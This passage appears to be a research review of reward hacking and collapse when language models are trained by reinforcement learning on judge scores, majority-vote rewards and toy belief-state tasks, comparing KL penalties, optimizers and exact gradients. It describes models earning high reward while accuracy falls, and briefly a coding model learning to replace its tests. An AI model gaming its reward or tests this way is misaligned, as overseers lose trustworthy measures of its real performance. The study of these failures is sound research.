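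Results with language models conflict on whether a KL penalty reduces reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a judge model's scores and tried four KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Measured with a stronger judge, hacking was similar at every weight and without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found a large benefit when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K using a judge's scores. True accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a tuned KL penalty and to 67.8% with their own penalty on the gradient norm.

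A KL penalty may help partly by delaying over-optimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Two runs can follow the same curve, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, yet the one that ends at a KL divergence of 7 looks successful and the one that ends at 100 looks like a failure. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization even at a given KL divergence.

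On a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues did more than delay the decline by regularly resetting the reference policy to the current one, so that the penalty no longer held the policy near its starting point. The resets gave higher gold scores than any fixed penalty weight tested and raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. KL divergence alone therefore doesn't determine answer quality. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, though, the resets made no real difference, as the win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

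There is still little evidence on how the learning rate affects when hacking begins in full-sized language models. A useful comparison would record both the step and the KL divergence at which hacking begins. If a lower rate made hacking begin at a later step but at the same KL divergence, it would have slowed training without making it safer.

### Is the reward responsible?

A second scorer not used in training can reveal reward hacking, because its scores diverge from the training reward when the model hacks that reward. This check is especially important when the reward is computed from the model's own answers. To show that the reward is the cause, an experimenter has to correct the reward while keeping the optimizer's settings the same. If the same hack appears with another optimizer, it can't be explained by a quirk of the first optimizer.

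| Case | Second scorer | Corrected or different reward, same optimizer | Same hack by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model | Better gold scores with larger proxies | Yes, best-of-n sampling |
| *Steering RL Training* | Full set of tests | Hacking near 0 instead of 79% | No test |
| Format-only reward | Last number in the answer | Accuracy rose | No test |
| Gernitis | Check of the final answer | No collapse | No test |
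| EleutherAI | Secure grader | No test | No test |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Check of the final answer | 72.9% accuracy instead of 1.9% | No test |
| Li and colleagues | Exact probabilities | Accuracy depended on which errors they fixed | Yes, Adam and plain SGD |

In one of the clearest comparisons, by Ackermann and colleagues, the same model reached 72.9% on GSM8K with no added penalty when a program, rather than the judge, checked its answers. The optimizer could evidently train the model well, so the judge's errors were necessary for the collapse, but they were not sufficient, since the gradient-norm penalty prevented it even with the judge.

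Correcting only part of a reward can give a misleading answer. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had the grader accept two wrong answers to each question, one shared by all questions and one question-specific. They compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. True accuracy was 0.987 after fixing the shared error and 0.909 after fixing the question-specific ones. At three times the learning rate, the gap widened to 38 percentage points. The measured reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the reward curve would not have shown which repair had worked.

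Stronger penalties for hacking can also reduce it outside the training tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked less on two separate coding benchmarks as the penalty increased.

The coding, format and process-reward cases all lack a run with a different optimizer. The coding case would be the best place to add one, because its hack appeared in every run and its code is public. Training Qwen3-4B with SGD or Muon, using steps the same size as AdamW's, would show whether the optimizer affects how soon the model learns to replace its tests.

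## Small models trained on one reward with several optimizers

Researchers have already trained very small models on a fixed reward with different optimizers. In three studies from 2026, policies collapsed both under SGD and under Adam or AdamW. They lost accuracy or variety, but the training reward stayed high throughout, so these results are better evidence of reward hacking and narrowing than of a lasting fall in reward.

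### Rewarding agreement

In majority voting, the model answers each problem several times without being given the correct answer. The most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used this reward in a reinforcement learning loop, so the labels change as the model's answers change.

This loop reinforces whichever answer is already most common. If a problem has two possible answers and the policy gives the first one 60% of the time, that answer wins the vote in a group of three with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Training makes it more common, so it wins later votes more often. Once the policy gives it 90% of the time, it wins 97% of the votes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is right.

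Majority voting helps at first if the model's most common answers are mostly right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. Early in training, majority voting matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team tuned the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, but nearly every run still deteriorated, and the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. The four settings did not include the learning rate or the optimizer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting.

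*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that the early gains occur because each update combines gradients from many problems, so independent voting errors partly cancel, though errors that push every problem's gradient in the same direction don't. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows an extreme case of such a shared error. After 846 steps of majority voting on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 both to a question about a sucrose solution and to one about the speed of a wheel. Its reasoning contained the correct results, but every attempt ended with 0 and earned full reward.

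### A critical number of problems

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces two effects to the parameters that problems share. One is that a model gives the same answer to different problems. The other, found by He, Zuo and colleagues, is that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. A loop within each problem can't explain either effect.

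In Ding's toy model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The policy's log-odds of answering + to problem i are:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v shifts the answers to all N problems, with strength λ. In a language model, v might stand for a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. If p is the probability of +, a vote among three answers pushes the log-odds by an average of:

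F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Under SGD with learning rate η, the log-odds then change at this rate:

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

The first term comes from uᵢ, which receives a gradient only when its problem is in the batch, so it learns more slowly as N grows. The second comes from v, which learns from every batch.

Suppose half the problems start at log-odds of +0.5 and half at −0.5, so the policy gives its preferred answer 62% of the time. Their pushes on v cancel. If chance then raises all the log-odds by 0.1, the pushes become F(0.6) = 0.067 and F(−0.4) = −0.047. Their average, +0.010, moves v further towards +. If the problems start at +2 and −2 instead, the same shift produces an average push of −0.004, which moves v back. Such a shift grows if the policy starts out giving its preferred answer less than 79% of the time (log-odds within ±1.32), and shrinks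 if it starts above that.

The outcome depends on which process is faster. If the policy soon becomes confident on each problem, the problems keep their separate answers. With more problems this takes longer, and the shared shift has more time to grow. The critical number of problems is approximately:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

Here, a is the initial size of the log-odds, F* = 0.096 is the push at the 79% boundary, and δ is the size of the random shift that starts the process. Ding fitted the numerator to simulations and got 2.64. For λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the formula gives 2.64 / (0.01 × 0.514) = 514 problems, close to the 536 in the matching simulations. In collapsing runs, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the policy gave every problem the same answer.

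### GRPO and Adam in the toy model

Replacing REINFORCE with GRPO barely changed the critical number, from 536 to 548. With three answers per problem, GRPO's average push is √2 times REINFORCE's at every level of confidence, so both sides of the race speed up equally. REINFORCE's average push comes entirely from unanimous groups, whereas GRPO gives those groups zero advantage and learns from the two-to-one splits. Larger groups made GRPO more stable, raising the critical number to 793 with five answers, 876 with eight and 1,557 with sixteen.

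Adam made a bigger difference, raising the critical number of problems at λ = 0.2 from about 100 with SGD to 899. The number was still proportional to 1/λ², falling to 378 at λ = 0.3 and 136 at λ = 0.5.

Adam helps because it enlarges the steps of parameters that rarely receive a gradient. With 1,024 problems and batches of 32, uᵢ gets a gradient on one step in 32. Its root-mean-square gradient is therefore √(1/32) = 0.18 times the size of the gradients it does receive, which makes its steps about 5.7 times larger than if it received such gradients on every step. The shared parameter gets no such boost, so the policy becomes confident on individual problems before the shared shift has grown much.

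An experimenter with 300 problems at λ = 0.2 would probably see a collapse with SGD but not with Adam, and might blame SGD. With several thousand problems, training would collapse with both optimizers. In this model, the voting reward and the shared parameter create the instability, and the optimizer changes how many problems are needed to trigger it.

The ninefold difference may not hold elsewhere. Ding used one learning rate for Adam and did not match its step size to SGD's. Adam's advantage also depends on each problem having its own parameter. A language model shares its weights across many problems, so the advantage could be much smaller there.

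### Removing the shared direction

Ding also trained a two-layer Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version runs the network twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts the second output from the first, which cancels any shift common to all inputs. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. After Ding added a strong shared bias to the output, 335 of 336 runs collapsed under the same reward and training method. This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the collapse. All these runs used SGD and REINFORCE, so they don't test the effect of the optimizer.

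The theory predicted the Transformer's behaviour less well. For one confident starting model, it predicted almost no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems stopped the network from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy stayed near chance because the network learned another arbitrary rule. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

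### Thresholds that an optimizer can't move

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied how strongly training must favour variety to prevent a collapse under agreement rewards. Let V be the total push on the policy's logits, from the reward and the variety term together. The weights θ then change at the rate:

dθ/dt = A Jᵀ V

J describes how the logits depend on the weights, and A is the optimizer's scaling, which is always positive. When V is zero, the policy is at rest whatever the value of A. SGD and an idealised Adam therefore have the same resting points, provided the weights can move the logits in every direction. The proof assumes exact gradients and excludes momentum.

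One variety term pulls the policy towards giving all n answers equally often. Only collapsed policies are stable when the term's strength, c, is below 1/n, and only the uniform policy is stable when c is above n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers, these limits are 0.10 and 0.28. Between them, both kinds of policy can be stable, and the outcome depends on where training starts. In the experiments, it also depended on the optimizer, the learning rate and the random seed.

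Hwang and Hwang trained a small network with 256 possible actions using SGD and AdamW, and changed the learning rate by up to a factor of ten under both. The strength needed to prevent collapse varied by a factor of at most 1.09. It was generally further above the theoretical value with AdamW than with SGD. AdamW's steps don't shrink as the policy approaches a resting point and can carry it past the edge of the stable region.

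The loss made a much larger difference in a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which used majority voting, AdamW and a bonus for rare answers. Suppose seven of eight answers agree. Each of the seven gets a reward of 1. The eighth gets 0, but its bonus is larger than theirs by c × ln 7 = 1.95c, where c is the bonus's weight. Its total is therefore higher than theirs if c is above 0.51. If the software adds the bonus after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.33 here, the reward gap is 3.02 instead of 1, and c must exceed 1.55.

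With c = 0.6 and the bonus added before the division, at most 2% of the problems they counted had collapsed onto one answer by step 200 in any of six seeds. When the same bonus was added after the division, 62% to 77% had collapsed. However, single answers were less accurate with the bonus added before the division (36.5%) than with no bonus (48.1%), because concentrating on the majority answer helped on these problems.

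### Distinctions that the reward ignores

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a collapse in which the policy stops using information that the reward ignores. They pretrained four-layer Transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. To predict the next token well, a network has to estimate the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. These probabilities are called its belief state.

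Each hidden state combines two variables, and the reward depends on only one of them. At a query, the network chooses a token and earns a reward if the token belongs to the right class. Each class contains two equally rewarded tokens, and the pretrained network chooses between them using its belief about the second variable.

After reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the network strongly favoured one token in each class, largely regardless of the sequence. It still earned the reward, so collapse here means that its decisions lost distinctions between sequences, not that reward fell. A linear readout could still recover most of the information about the second variable from the network's activations.

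Li, Zheng and colleagues compared the network's preference between two equally rewarded tokens before and after training:

log-odds after ≈ γ × log-odds before + shift

If γ is 1 and the shift is zero, the preference hasn't changed. If γ is near zero, the sequence no longer affects the choice.

| Training | γ at the end |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| Exact gradient | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| A tenth of the learning rate | 0.50 to 0.60 |
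| GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.04 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

All 48 runs in the first two rows collapsed. Each row covers eight seeds for each of three pretrained networks. The KL penalty prevented collapse in all twelve control runs. This was expected because the penalty preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers.

SGD also led to collapse, but more slowly than AdamW. Li, Zheng and colleagues don't report matched step sizes for this comparison, so SGD may simply have taken smaller steps. With a tenth of the learning rate, the reward took eight times as long to level off, and γ again fell below 1 before it did. The lower rate therefore delayed both learning and collapse.

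### Replacing the sampled gradient with the exact one

GRPO estimates its gradient from a few sampled answers. In this task an answer is a single token, so the researchers could calculate the expected reward over all possible answers:

J(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) q(a | h)

Here h is the sequence so far, π(a | h) is the probability that the policy chooses token a, and q(a | h) is the probability that a earns the reward. The gradient of this sum contains no noise from sampling answers.

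Using the exact gradient is a stronger control than swapping optimizers. If a policy collapses under both SGD and AdamW, noise could still be the cause, because both optimizers receive noisy gradients. If it collapses under only one, the difference may come from the step size. The exact gradient has no answer-sampling noise, so a collapse that persists under it can't depend on that noise or on how an optimizer handles it.

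The collapse persisted in these networks and became more complete. Where the original network gave two tokens equal probability, the trained network made one several hundred times as likely as the other. The exact gradient also omits GRPO's group average and division by the standard deviation, so neither is necessary for the collapse.

Even in the control, each update used a random batch of 256 sequences, and AdamW determined the step size. The runs with SGD and with a lower learning rate address AdamW's effect on the step size.

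Another control suggests that the network's shared features contribute to collapse. When Li, Zheng and colleagues trained only the output layer, the policy didn't collapse within 5,000 steps. When they trained the inner layers too, a slight preference for one token grew across all sequences. This resembles the shared shift in Ding's model, although here the reward comes from the hidden state rather than from the model's own votes.

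### From toy models to billions of parameters

The same belief-state task had the opposite result in larger models. Li, Zheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kind of sequences, written in letters. Without a KL penalty, the models amplified their original preferences by a factor of ten to twenty, and no run collapsed. One run continued for seventeen times as long as the reward took to level off and still didn't reverse. The researchers could not explain the difference. A toy model can therefore show that collapse is possible without a particular optimizer, but not that the same mechanism operates in a billion-parameter run.

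The starting network affected the result even among the small models. With another hidden-state process, the final γ ranged from 1.09 to 2.04 across three pretrained networks but varied by at most 0.26 between seeds of the same network. Several seeds of one base model can therefore give similar results even when another base model would give a different one.

Toy models also leave out parts of the training loop that caused trouble in earlier cases. Their answers are too short for rounding errors to build up over thousands of tokens, and they process no search results or other tool output. None of the three studies tested Muon, so their results can't explain its failures on mathematics problems.

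Nobody can compute the exact gradient for long answers by adding up every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹⁷ answers of 100 tokens. A practical substitute is to sample more answers per question. Sampling sixteen times as many reduces the random sampling error to a quarter. If a large model still collapsed at the same KL divergence, sampling error would be an unlikely cause. Training-inference mismatch would remain a possible cause, because it biases the gradient and a larger sample doesn't remove bias.
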